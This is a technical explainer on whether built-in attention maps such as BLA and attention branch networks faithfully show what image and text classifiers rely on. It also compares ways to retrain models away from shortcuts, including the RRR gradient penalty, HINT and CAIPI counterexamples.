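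To give the scoring more context, they added a *global concept vector*, a learned summary of the whole grid, to each cell's features. The scores fell to around −1,000 and the hard mask kept only one cell. They suspect that the vector let the module become very certain about which cell to select. Adding the vector could also make the bound ineffective. The score becomes *u*·(*c* + *f*ᵢ), where *c* is the concept vector, so every cell's score shifts by the same amount, *u*·*c*. This shift doesn't change the softmax weights, but it can change which scores the bound affects. If all four scores in the example fall by 1,000, none is positive any more and min(*x*, 0) leaves them unchanged. The softmax weights go back to 0.61, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.03, and cell 1 alone has the highest score.

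To reduce the context, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each cell's score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The resulting maps were poorly focused. Because the cells no longer competed for weight, training put little pressure on the module to give any of them a low weight.

### Which maps people preferred

In the same paper, 62 unpaid volunteers compared explanations in pairs. For each question, they saw a photograph and two maps in random order, and were told that two systems had based their decisions on the highlighted parts. They were then asked, "Which system behaves more reasonably?" and could also answer that the two were equally reasonable. They answered four questions for each comparison and dataset, or 36 in all. In this study, BLA is the version with the threshold.

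| BLA compared with | Chose BLA | Chose the other map | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| L2X on features | 53% | 22% | 24% |
| A BLA map from a different photograph | 79% | 6% | 13% |

The comparison with maps from other photographs tested whether BLA's maps depend on the image at all, and they clearly do. The preference for BLA over Grad-CAM is also large. Baumhauer and colleagues call this preference strong evidence that BLA will be a useful tool, and Satriani and colleagues, two of whom also worked on BLA, still list it among the method's advantages in 2026.

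But this preference is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. A program that outlined the animal in every photograph without using any classifier would probably have done well too. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that gains in plausibility did not reliably bring gains in faithfulness.

Measuring how well people perform with an explanation doesn't solve this problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the classifier's reasoning.

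The study also doesn't show how useful BLA is for correcting a model, because none of the classifiers had a planted shortcut and participants therefore had no known fault to find. A method that people like because it usually highlights the animal may or may not reveal that a classifier relies on the background.

### Adding the module to a finished classifier

Developers can also train BLA after the rest of the model. Baumhauer and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and head of trained classifiers and trained only the module's weights *u*. Average accuracy was about the same as when the head and module were trained together. It was 82.65% compared with 82.69% on dog breeds, and 66.50% compared with 68.01% on birds, where the difference was not significant. Results varied much more between runs when only the module was trained, with a standard error on birds about ten times as large.

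The frozen head is also relevant to the problem that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X. The head was fully trained before the module existed, so the two could not have learned a shared code. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that BLA doesn't depend on such a code, although nobody ran the test with a separate predictor on BLA.

Once the BLA module is trained, its map is a built-in explanation if the head predicts from the selected cells. The same map is post-hoc if the original classifier keeps predicting from all 49 cells and the module only supplies a picture. Users can't tell from the map which way the developers connected the module.

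When used post hoc, the module may not select the cells that led the original classifier to its answer, because it is trained to select cells that help the head give the *right* label. Suppose the classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf because of snow in the background. A module that has learned to ignore snow would highlight the dog, and the user would not see the cause of the error. The module is less likely to fail to highlight a shortcut that predicts the training labels, because selecting it helps the head predict them too.

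To see how well the maps describe the original classifiers, Baumhauer and colleagues compared them with LIME scores based on 1,000 altered copies of each photograph. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 for cats and dogs, 0.47 for dog breeds and 0.37 for birds. Grad-CAM scored 0.47, 0.33 and 0.08, respectively. This agreement is moderate at best, and LIME is itself a post-hoc method with its own errors. BLA's practical advantage is speed, since it needs one pass through the network while LIME needed 1,000.

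AI4Europe's *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* presents a similar method, L-CAM. Developers insert an attention mechanism into a frozen classifier and train the mechanism by applying its maps to either the features or the input image.

### The attention branch network

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, use a separate branch of the network to produce the attention map. Mitsuhara and colleagues edited the maps from this type of network by hand. To build an attention branch network (ABN), developers split an existing network, such as a ResNet, at one of its later layers. The part before the split is the feature extractor, which turns the image into a stack of feature grids *g*. The part after it becomes the *perception branch*, which makes the final prediction. The *attention branch*, which produces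 the map, sits between them.

The attention branch applies further convolutions to *g* until it has one grid for each class. It averages over each grid and applies a softmax to make its own prediction of the class probabilities. It also merges the grids into one with a small convolution and applies a sigmoid to get an attention map *M* with values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies every feature grid by *M*, cell by cell, and the perception branch classifies the result.

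Training minimises the sum of two cross-entropies, *L* = *L*ₐₜₜ + *L*ₚₑᵣ, one for each branch's prediction. The attention branch's prediction is not used in the final answer. Its loss is meant to train the class grids to respond where there is evidence for a class, which may be why ABN can use a sigmoid when BLA could not.

Fukui and colleagues tested two ways of applying the map, *M*·*g* and (1 + *M*)·*g*, and made the latter their default. The choice affects what a dark area on the map means. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in two cells, one with *M* = 0.9 and the other with *M* = 0.1. Under *M*·*g* the values become 1.8 and 0.2, so the dark cell is almost removed. Under (1 + *M*)·*g* they become 3.8 and 2.2. The dark cell keeps its full original value, and no cell's value can more than double. A dark background on a map applied this way therefore doesn't mean that the network ignores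 the background.

ABN made the classifiers more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the error of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 24.14% to 23.28% with *M*·*g* and to 22.82% with (1 + *M*)·*g*. On ImageNet, the error of a 152-layer ResNet fell from 22.19% to 21.37%. The plain ResNets had neither the additional layers nor the second loss, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain comes from the map.

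ABN normally produces one map for the whole image, as BLA does, while Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class the user names. Fukui and colleagues show a photograph of a terrier and a seat belt in which ABN highlights both. They count this as a success, but the user can't tell from the map which object supports the predicted class. Their multi-task version produces a separate map for each task, so a network that predicts 40 facial attributes produces 40 maps, which highlight the mouth, eyes or hair depending on the attribute.

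*Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) applies this design to a visual foundation model, a large pretrained image network. It still multiplies the features by the attention map and trains on the predictions of both branches.

In all these networks, the map weights features that earlier layers have computed from the whole image. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) instead describes a model that first selects regions of the image, then computes new features from those regions alone, with attention to all other patches set to zero. The rest of the image can then affect the prediction only through the choice of regions.

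## Whether built-in attention is more faithful than a saliency map

Baumhauer and colleagues write that a built-in explanation gives accurate insight into some aspects of a model "by construction", whereas with a post-hoc explanation one always has to ask whether it matches the model's calculations. As a case for letting users correct attention maps, the argument has four steps:

1. The network computes its prediction from the attention map.
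2. So changing the map can change the prediction.
3. So the map shows what the model relied on.
4. So correcting the map corrects what the model relies on.

Built-in attention maps affect the model's prediction, as Mitsuhara and colleagues showed by editing the maps by hand. But they can still be a poor guide to the model's reasons.

### How much a change to the map matters

A highlighted cell is one that the model used, but the highlight doesn't reveal what the cell contributed. For BLA, the contribution is easy to calculate. The head receives the average of the kept cells, and if the head is a single linear layer, the score for a class is exactly the average of the scores it would give each kept cell alone. Suppose the mask keeps three cells of a photograph:

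| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" minus score for "wolf" | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average if the user removes this cell | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | |

The network predicts "dog". The mask highlights all three cells equally, but only cell 1 supports that prediction, and cell 3 is evidence for "wolf". Developers could display each cell's score next to the mask with almost no extra work.

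Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how much attention weights matter in text classifiers that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. In one type of model that attends to whole sentences, they tried removing the most attended sentence and, separately, a random one. For 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is partly because documents are repetitive. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

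They then removed items in order of attention until the class changed, and did the same in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. A ranking by importance would need the fewest removals. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did, so a post-hoc calculation on the attention layer found the decisive items better than the weights themselves. Often the class changed only after they had removed many items with tiny weights. BLA's hard mask avoids that last problem because a dropped cell adds nothing to the average.

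*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) summarises the debate about whether attention can serve as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention is often uncorrelated with gradient scores, and that a completely different set of weights can often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that these findings don't disprove that attention is useful as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. In one test, they also found alternative weights through adversarial training, which suggests that attention isn't always faithful.

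The reply still has some merit. If a dog fills thirty cells with similar feature vectors, BLA could keep any ten of them and produce nearly the same average, but the head would still have used the ten on the map. In practice, though, users who erase part of the map and see no change can't tell whether that part was irrelevant or redundant.

Bastings and Filippova also report that random attention weights barely affect text classification, while uniform weights make translation much worse. Findings from text classifiers may therefore not apply to models that depend on attention. BLA seems closer to the text classifiers, since its networks are about as accurate without the mask.

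### Reading the corner through the digit

A cell highlighted by the BLA mask can contain information from far outside the patch beneath it, even though laying the mask over the photograph suggests that the information comes from that patch. The network can therefore use a shortcut through a cell whose patch doesn't show it.

The small network that Baumhauer and colleagues used for handwritten 3s and 8s is large enough for this. Suppose it learns from Decoy MNIST, where the grey square has brightness 180 for every 3 and 55 for every 8. The network has three convolutions with 5×5 filters, each of which can copy a value up to two cells in any direction. After each of the first two, max pooling halves the grid by keeping the largest value in every 2×2 block. These weights would move the brightness of a square in the top-left corner to the centre of the grid:

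1. The first convolution copies the image unchanged. Pooling shrinks it to 14×14 cells, and the square now fills the 2×2 cells in the corner.
2. The second convolution copies every value two cells down and two to the right. Pooling shrinks the grid to 7×7, which leaves the brightness in the second row and second column.
3. The third convolution copies it another two cells down and two to the right, to the fourth row and fourth column. This is the centre cell.

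Three more channels can do the same for the other corners. Those corners are normally black, so the centre cell can add up all four values to get the brightness of the square. If the mask keeps only the centre cell, the user sees a highlight in the middle of the digit. The head outputs "3" if the value is above 118 and "8" otherwise, and classifies every training image correctly without using the strokes.

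Training might not find these weights, but BLA does not rule them out. The map correctly shows which cell the head used, but the user wrongly assumes that the cell describes the digit.

In the larger classifiers, every cell can depend on every pixel, because they use EfficientNet-B0, whose blocks average each channel over the entire image and use the averages to rescale the channels. Baumhauer and colleagues mention that the mask could instead be displayed by spreading each cell over its *receptive field*, the area of the image that can influence it. This would be more faithful but much less useful. In the network for 3s and 8s, the centre cell's receptive field is 32 pixels wide and the image is only 28, so the display would highlight everything.

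Grad-CAM also uses the last convolutional layer and has the same weakness. An input gradient doesn't, because it traces the calculation back to the pixels. In the example, with the mask held fixed, the gradient would be non-zero only in the corners. A user who has only the BLA map can test for the problem by holding the mask fixed and changing the image outside the highlighted area. If the prediction changes, the kept cells contain information from outside that area.

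Serrano and Smith found evidence that context has this effect in text. They compared classifiers whose word vectors drew on the whole text, two neighbouring words on each side, or no context. With less context, they needed to remove far fewer words to change the predicted class. Without context, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. A map is therefore easier to trust when each word is encoded without context, but classifiers built this way were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than those that used the whole text.

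### Selections that encode the answer

A selection can also be misleading because the choice of cells can itself encode the prediction, as with L2X's single pixels. Jethani and colleagues proved that such encoding is optimal when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature. The best joint solution then selects at most one feature per input.

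The problem also appeared in a medical task. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to recognise enlarged hearts from ten selected patches of a chest X-ray. It was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% accurate with a separate predictor that couldn't learn the code. Guessing would give about 50%. In this case, experts could see that something was wrong. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, L2X had an average rank of 3.57, against 1.08 for REAL-X. Another common check, training a new model on the selected patches and measuring its accuracy, would have missed the problem because the new model could learn the same code.

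BLA makes such codes harder to form because its head receives only the average *v* of the kept cells, which doesn't record where the cells were or how many there were. L2X leaves each selected pixel in place and sets the others to zero, so its predictor also receives the pixel's position. In MNIST, a single pixel can be in any of 784 positions, and ten are enough to encode the digit. If every cell in BLA had the same feature vector *f*, then *v* would equal *f* for any mask, and the choice of cells would give the head no information.

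Real cells differ, so the mask can still pass some information to the head through its choice of cells. If one cell contains *a* and another contains *b*, the head can receive *a*, *b* or (*a* + *b*)/2, depending on the mask. A selector that had already classified the image could keep a patch of grass for every dog and a patch of sky for every wolf, and the head could learn to predict "dog" from grass and "wolf" from sky.

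However, BLA's selector can't easily determine the answer, because it decides whether to keep each cell from that cell's vector alone. It could keep grass for dogs and drop it for wolves only if the vectors of grass cells already differed between the two kinds of photograph. For that, the cells would have to contain information from outside their patches.

BLA's protection against codes therefore depends on the receptive field. The selector can choose cells according to the rest of the image when receptive fields are wide, but not when each cell is computed only from its own patch. Freezing the convolutional layers helps, because they then can't learn to encode the answer in the cells. Baumhauer and colleagues froze these layers for their photographs but trained the whole network for 3s and 8s.

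The attention branch network (ABN) is more vulnerable to this problem because it leaves every cell in place, which passes the pattern of the map to later layers. The attention branch also learns to classify the image, so the final classifier could learn to infer that branch's prediction from the pattern. The test with a separate predictor would be a good way to check whether it does.

### The right place but the wrong property

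Even if each cell described only its own patch, the map would show where the model attended but not which property it used there. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that BLA and Grad-CAM are both interpretable because they reduce features to their location.

Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise ripe fruit, and all the photographs of ripe fruit came from a camera with a warmer tint. The network could judge ripeness by the tint of the fruit's skin. Its attention map would highlight the fruit, where a person would also look, so the user would see nothing to correct. A saliency map would have the same limitation. Bastings and Filippova concede that a list of word scores is an explanation only "in a very narrow sense", and that it's hardly possible to understand a deep model fully from its inputs alone.

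### What a correction to the map can achieve

In the network that reads the corner through the centre cell, the attention on the corner is already zero. If the user correctly marks the square in the corner as irrelevant, a penalty on attention to the square is also zero, so training changes nothing. The model appears to ignore the square from the start, although it still reads it through the centre cell.

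Training can also create this situation. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to give less attention to a set of "impermissible" words. The models did so, but demonstrably still relied on those words. The researchers wanted to show that attention can be deceptive, but a user who marks a word as irrelevant makes much the same request, and the intent behind a request doesn't affect training. If other words' vectors also contain information about the marked word, the model can satisfy the request by moving attention to them without changing what it relies on.

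Correcting the map is therefore most likely to work if the model cannot get the marked information any other way. Networks that compute their features only from the selected regions come closest to meeting this condition, though their choice of regions could still encode the answer.

### The case for post-hoc explanations

Bastings and Filippova argue that most research on attention as explanation aims to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and is implicitly meant for developers who need a faithful answer. They see no reason to prefer attention over saliency methods for this purpose. Saliency methods usually take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention describes only one point in it, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods also require little computation, since many need only one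 forward and one backward pass through the network, and computing a gradient takes a single line of code.

They acknowledge that saliency methods have limits. A method that deletes words can create inputs unlike anything the model has seen, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, and cite a study in which people completed a task faster with attention trained on human annotations.

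A user who corrects a model first has to find the error. Like a developer, they need a faithful account of what mattered to the model, so the argument for saliency maps applies. They then need something they can change to make the correction, which a saliency map doesn't provide. A system could reasonably use a different kind of explanation for each step, for example by showing an input gradient next to a BLA map and treating a disagreement between them as a warning.

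Oh (2024) defends post-hoc methods in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, despite severe criticisms of them. These include proofs that explanations that are both interpretable and faithful are computationally intractable for most non-trivial models, and that widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Oh replies that scientists often want to understand a phenomenon rather than the model. An approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis, for example about a disease, that they can then test by experiment. Oh also draws on the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can fully explain how the process works.

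This defence doesn't transfer well to correcting models. Oh assumes that the model approximates the phenomenon well, and a model that relies on a hospital tag doesn't. The user also wants to know about the model itself, so an explanation that leads to a true hypothesis about bones but misses the tag has failed.

A user can be justified in trusting a saliency method that has repeatedly found planted shortcuts in similar models, even if its scores are approximations. It is fair to judge built-in attention by the same standard of reliability.

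### Building named concepts into a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that post-hoc methods are used to look for something that ordinary training never created. Training rewards a model only for its predictions, so its internal quantities don't have to correspond to ideas a person could name, and its output doesn't have to depend on such ideas. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect the idea "sport" even if the model never uses it. Two equally accurate models can also work differently inside, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other.

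This argument is stronger for concepts than for inputs. Every model's inputs are pixels or words that a person can recognise, and its output depends on them. Madsen and colleagues make a narrower complaint about saliency methods, which is that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes and that deleting a word gives the model an unfamiliar input. Their model, Steerling-8B, still scores input words with integrated gradients, a post-hoc method. But it was trained to restore words hidden behind a special marker, so the marker is a familiar way to represent a missing word. They use the marker as the starting point for the gradients. The improvement comes from how they trained the model, while the explanation method stays the same.

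They set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- *Nativeness*: the quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts how much the output will change when someone alters one of those quantities.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for such alterations.
- *Interpretation*: the human description of each quantity is accurate.
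- *Coverage*: the quantities account for at least a set share of the prediction.

A BLA mask satisfies nativeness, and it has full coverage because all information passes through the kept cells. It doesn't satisfy agreement on its own, because it highlights cells equally even when their effects are very different. Validity is doubtful for hand edits, which may give the head combinations of cells it never received in training. The network that gets information about the corner through the centre cell fails on interpretation, because "the middle of the digit" misdescribes what the cell contains. Madsen and colleagues discuss the same failure, known as *concept leakage*, using the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender.

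Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. An automated system labelled the training text with these concepts in short passages. Between the main network and the output layer, a concept module splits the hidden state *h*, the vector from which the model predicts a word, into three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The first part, *k̂*, adds up a learned vector for each named concept, weighted by how active the concept is. The second, *û*, does the same for unnamed concepts, and there are three times as many of them. The residual *ε* is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is the sum of separate contributions. If "sports" has an activation of 0.8 and would add 5 points to the score of "stadium" at full strength, it contributes 4 points.

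But the paper defines the residual as *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*, so the three parts always add up to the original *h*, regardless of how good the concepts are. If someone sets "sports" to zero and the model recalculates the residual, the 4 points move into the residual and the output stays the same. The edit works only if the residual keeps its old value. The model uses the concepts mainly because of how Madsen and colleagues trained it. They randomly dropped parts of the residual, which forced the model to predict partly from the concepts, and added losses that push the concepts to match their labels and the residual to shrink. They warn that without such losses the residual could dominate, leaving the decomposition exact but practically empty.

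To check for this, they measured the concepts' share of the total size of the contributions, ignoring whether each part raises or lowers the score. The share was 0.876 after the second stage of training, but this includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a user could read by name is smaller. A language model rated how well each named concept matched the words it promotes, with an average of 3.77 out of 5. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage but rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

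The loss in ability appears to be moderate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. In smaller models, the concept measures improved with more training computation.

Madsen and colleagues present the concepts as a way to correct the model without retraining it. A user would find the concept behind an output and "steer" the model by strengthening or suppressing that concept. To strengthen it, the system adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers. They tested this on 72 random concepts by asking a language model to rate each continuation from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept and the quality of the text. They combined the two average ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

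| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the first stage, steering introduced the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the model not having been trained with such interventions. They therefore added four short phases to the second stage to train it to respond to injected concepts. This improved the results, but the combined score only roughly matched the earlier score from a plain prompt.

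Suppressing a concept for academic publishing by subtracting it from the word scores made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. Subtracting the concept only from words that it promotes solved this.

The initial failure is probably the most useful result for correcting models. The concepts were part of the architecture, but the model responded poorly to changes in them until it was trained to respond to them. The steering test also measures whether a chosen topic appears in a text, and controlling a topic is easier than removing a wrong reason for a prediction. A user who suppresses "sports" to stop a model from inferring someone's gender would need to know that no other concept, named or unnamed, supplies the same information.

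## Ways to turn a correction into a changed model

Once a user has marked the wrong reason for a prediction, a training procedure can change the model by penalising the explanation, adding altered copies of the data, or training an attention map inside the model. Penalising the explanation works with differentiable post-hoc maps, such as input gradients and Grad-CAM maps. Adding data requires only the feedback mask, while training the attention requires a built-in map.

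A very small model is enough to show how these differ. It has two input features with weights 1 and 3, and it predicts the positive class with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x*₁ + 3*x*₂)))

The input is (1, 1), the correct label is positive, and a user has marked feature two as irrelevant. The model gives the positive label a probability of *p* = 0.982, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.982 = 0.018. Further training on the label would hardly change the weights.

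### Penalising the explanation

The "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss of Ross and colleagues penalises the input gradient wherever the user has marked the input as irrelevant. For one input with the right label *y*, it is

*L* = −log *p*(*y*) + λ₁ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here *A*ᵢ is 1 if the user marked feature *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*, and the θⱼ are the model's parameters. The first term is the cross-entropy, the middle term is the explanation loss, and the last term is a standard penalty on large parameters.

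In the small model, Σₖ log *p*ₖ is log *p* + log(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *x*₂ is 3(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 3(1 − 2*p*) = −2.89, whose square is about 8.4. The cross-entropy is almost zero, but the penalty is large, so training will now change the weights.

Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class and found it comparable to the sum over classes, which was slightly more stable. In this example, though, the predicted class alone gives a derivative of 3(1 − *p*) = 0.054 and a penalty of only 0.003. The sum keeps the penalty large when the model is confident, as it usually is when it relies on a shortcut.

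With the sum, however, the penalty vanishes at *p* = 0.5 regardless of how much weight feature two has, because the factor 1 − 2*p* is zero. A model with weights −3 and 3 gives *p* = 0.5 for the input (1, 1), so its penalty there is zero even though it relies heavily on feature two. With more classes, the penalty also vanishes when all classes are equally probable.

Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the model less certain. With λ₁ = 1, no penalty on large parameters and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent reduces the weight of feature two from 3 to 2.38 and the penalty from 8.4 to 4.9. The step also reduces the weight of the *relevant* feature, from 1 to 0.94, because a smaller weight moves *p* closer to 0.5. The cross-entropy alone would increase both weights, but at 0.018 it has little effect.

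Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the explanation loss and the cross-entropy have similar magnitudes at the start of training. They found that a tenfold error made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ left the model no better than random guessing. Accuracy on held-out data can't guide the choice of λ₁ if those data contain the same shortcut.

Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients in relevant places instead, but decided against it because a confident model can have small gradients even for features it uses, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose to use a penalty rather than delete the marked features, since a person's mask may be imprecise.

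Only some images need a mask. On their dataset of coloured grids, Ross and colleagues switched the network from the corner rule to the other rule with about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. When they put some of the masked examples in every training batch, 50 masks were enough.

### Why a gradient penalty costs more

Gradient descent differentiates the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The RRR loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training must differentiate that derivative too. In the small model, this means computing how 3(1 − 2*p*) changes as the weights change. In a deep network, the software runs the image through the network, propagates derivatives back to the pixels, and then propagates derivatives through both calculations to reach the parameters.

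A model computes an attention map during the forward pass, before it makes its prediction. The training loss can compare the map directly with a mask, so training needs only first derivatives.

LIME would be far too slow for this kind of penalty because training requires new explanations whenever the parameters change. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per LIME explanation for Decoy MNIST and 0.000045 seconds per input gradient. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients.

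### The Grad-CAM version

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM gets its gradients. It kept the RRR formula but replaced each pixel *x*ᵢ with a feature *h*ᵢ of that layer, so the second round of differentiation covers a much shorter path.

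Friedrich and colleagues instead penalise the finished Grad-CAM map inside the mask. This constraint is weaker because Grad-CAM sets evidence against the class to zero, so the penalty misses it.

Schramowski and colleagues tested their version on a real shortcut. They photographed discs cut from healthy and diseased sugar beet leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than colour photographs, reached 99% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM maps for diseased leaves highlighted the agar. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so an outline of each leaf disc could serve as the mask.

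After retraining with the penalty, the maps highlighted the leaf, including the diseased spots, and accuracy was 95%. The test images contained the same shortcut, so a successful correction might lower accuracy slightly. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with the average background value, the corrected network scored 87% and the original 81%. When they used the average value of the whole image instead, the scores were 82% and 50%. Some of the original network's lost accuracy may be due to the unfamiliar backgrounds, but the corrected network clearly depended less on the background.

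The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They suggest that the colour images contain less information about the disease in the leaf tissue, so the network has less to use in place of the agar.

### Rewarding the right region

A user can also mark what *should* count. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *Taking a HINT* for models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often rely on the wording of the question, for example by answering "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas.

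HINT divides a photograph into regions and calculates each region's importance from the gradient of the right answer's score. It then compares the model's ranking of the regions with a person's, and for every pair in the wrong order, it adds the difference between their importances to the loss. Suppose the model gives the bananas an importance of 0.2, the market stall 0.5 and the floor 0.1, while a person ranks the bananas first, the stall second and the floor third. Only the bananas and the stall are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the bananas' importance exceeds the stall's, even if the stall still matters almost as much.

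The human rankings came from an earlier study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. The rankings covered about 6% of the training data. The common answers in the test set, VQA-CP, differ from those in the training set, so a model that has memorised typical answers does badly. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%.

Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, reward relevant words in text. They argue that it is often unrealistic to call a word completely irrelevant, but fairly easy to point out words that support a label. Their loss adds a penalty if raising a marked word's features would lower the score for the right label, and nothing otherwise:

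λ Σᵢ max(0, −*Z*ᵢ *G*ᵢ)

*Z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is marked, and *G*ᵢ is the sum of the gradient's entries for word *i*. The penalty applies to the words and to two later layers of the network.

On ACE, a dataset for detecting whether a sentence reports an event, training with the penalty raised the share of marked words with a positive gradient from 62% to 99%, and accuracy from 74.4% to 76.9%. To check whether the model relied more on the marked words, Ghaeini and colleagues deleted them. This cut the share of events the model found by 41%, compared with 33% for a model trained without the penalty. The model's reliance on these words therefore changed much less than its explanations did. One reason may be that any positive gradient, however small, satisfies the penalty.

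Rewarding a network for using the digit doesn't stop it from also using the grey square. Later work also uses an energy loss, which rewards a model for concentrating its explanation inside the marked region.

### Changing the data

CAIPI, the algorithm of Teso and Kersting, leaves the training objective alone and adds counterexamples to the data. It follows the loop of Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise, usually selects examples on which the classifier is uncertain, and explains predictions with LIME. If only the explanation is wrong, the correction takes three steps:

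1. The user marks the parts that LIME scored as relevant but that should not count.
2. For each marked part, the system makes *c* copies of the example with that part altered and the label unchanged.
3. It adds the example and its copies to the labelled data and retrains the classifier.

With three marked words and *c* = 5, the system would make 15 copies. It can alter a part by randomising it, changing it to another value, or replacing it with the corresponding part from another example of the same class. The last option would be a poor choice for Decoy MNIST, because a corner copied from another 3 contains either a square of brightness 180 or no square, so the copies would never pair a 3 with a shade other than 180.

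In the small model, a counterexample might change the input from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and keep the positive label. The model gives that label a probability of 0.12, so the cross-entropy is 2.13, compared with 0.018 for the original. The next training step on this copy lowers the weight of feature two and raises the weight of feature one, whereas the RRR penalty lowered both.

Teso and Kersting explain the effect geometrically for a classifier that separates the classes with a line and keeps the nearest examples at a fixed margin from it. If two copies of an example differ only in feature two and both lie exactly on the margin, the classifier gives them the same score, so the weight of feature two must be zero.

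Making the copies doesn't require the model's gradients or internal structure, so the method works with any classifier. Once someone has a mask, the update doesn't need an explanation, which only helps the user notice what to mark. CAIPI is still limited by its explanations, because users can mark only the parts that LIME scored as relevant and can't correct the square if LIME misses it.

Teso and Kersting tested the update with simulated feedback on a version of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) that has the same grey squares as Decoy MNIST. They randomised the square in copies of every training image. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one copy per image, and 85% with three or five. The RRR loss also reached 85%. Five copies make the training set six times as large, so the extra copies add a lot of training for little or no gain in accuracy.

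Counterexamples can fail if the model isn't suited to the rule they favour. On the coloured grids, they had little effect on a support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the margin between classes) that tends to spread its weight over many features. But a version that favours using only a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

The user also needs a sensible way to alter the marked part. Randomising a square is easy, but it is less clear how to randomise a blur or the lighting of a whole photograph. A more drastic option is to remove the background and train only on the foreground.

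### Accuracy, time and feedback

Friedrich and colleagues compared these methods on the same small convolutional network, with simulated masks for every training image. Their version of HINT rewards agreement between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the digit or garment, instead of comparing rankings. The training times are for 50 passes through the digits.

| Method | Accuracy on digits with squares | Accuracy on clothes with squares | Training time |
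|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 96 s |
| RRR with input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 492 s |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 291 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 178 s |

Without the squares, the network reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothes, so the RRR loss and counterexamples removed nearly all the damage. Counterexamples roughly double the training time because they double the data. RRR with input gradients takes about five times as long as ordinary training because it computes second derivatives.

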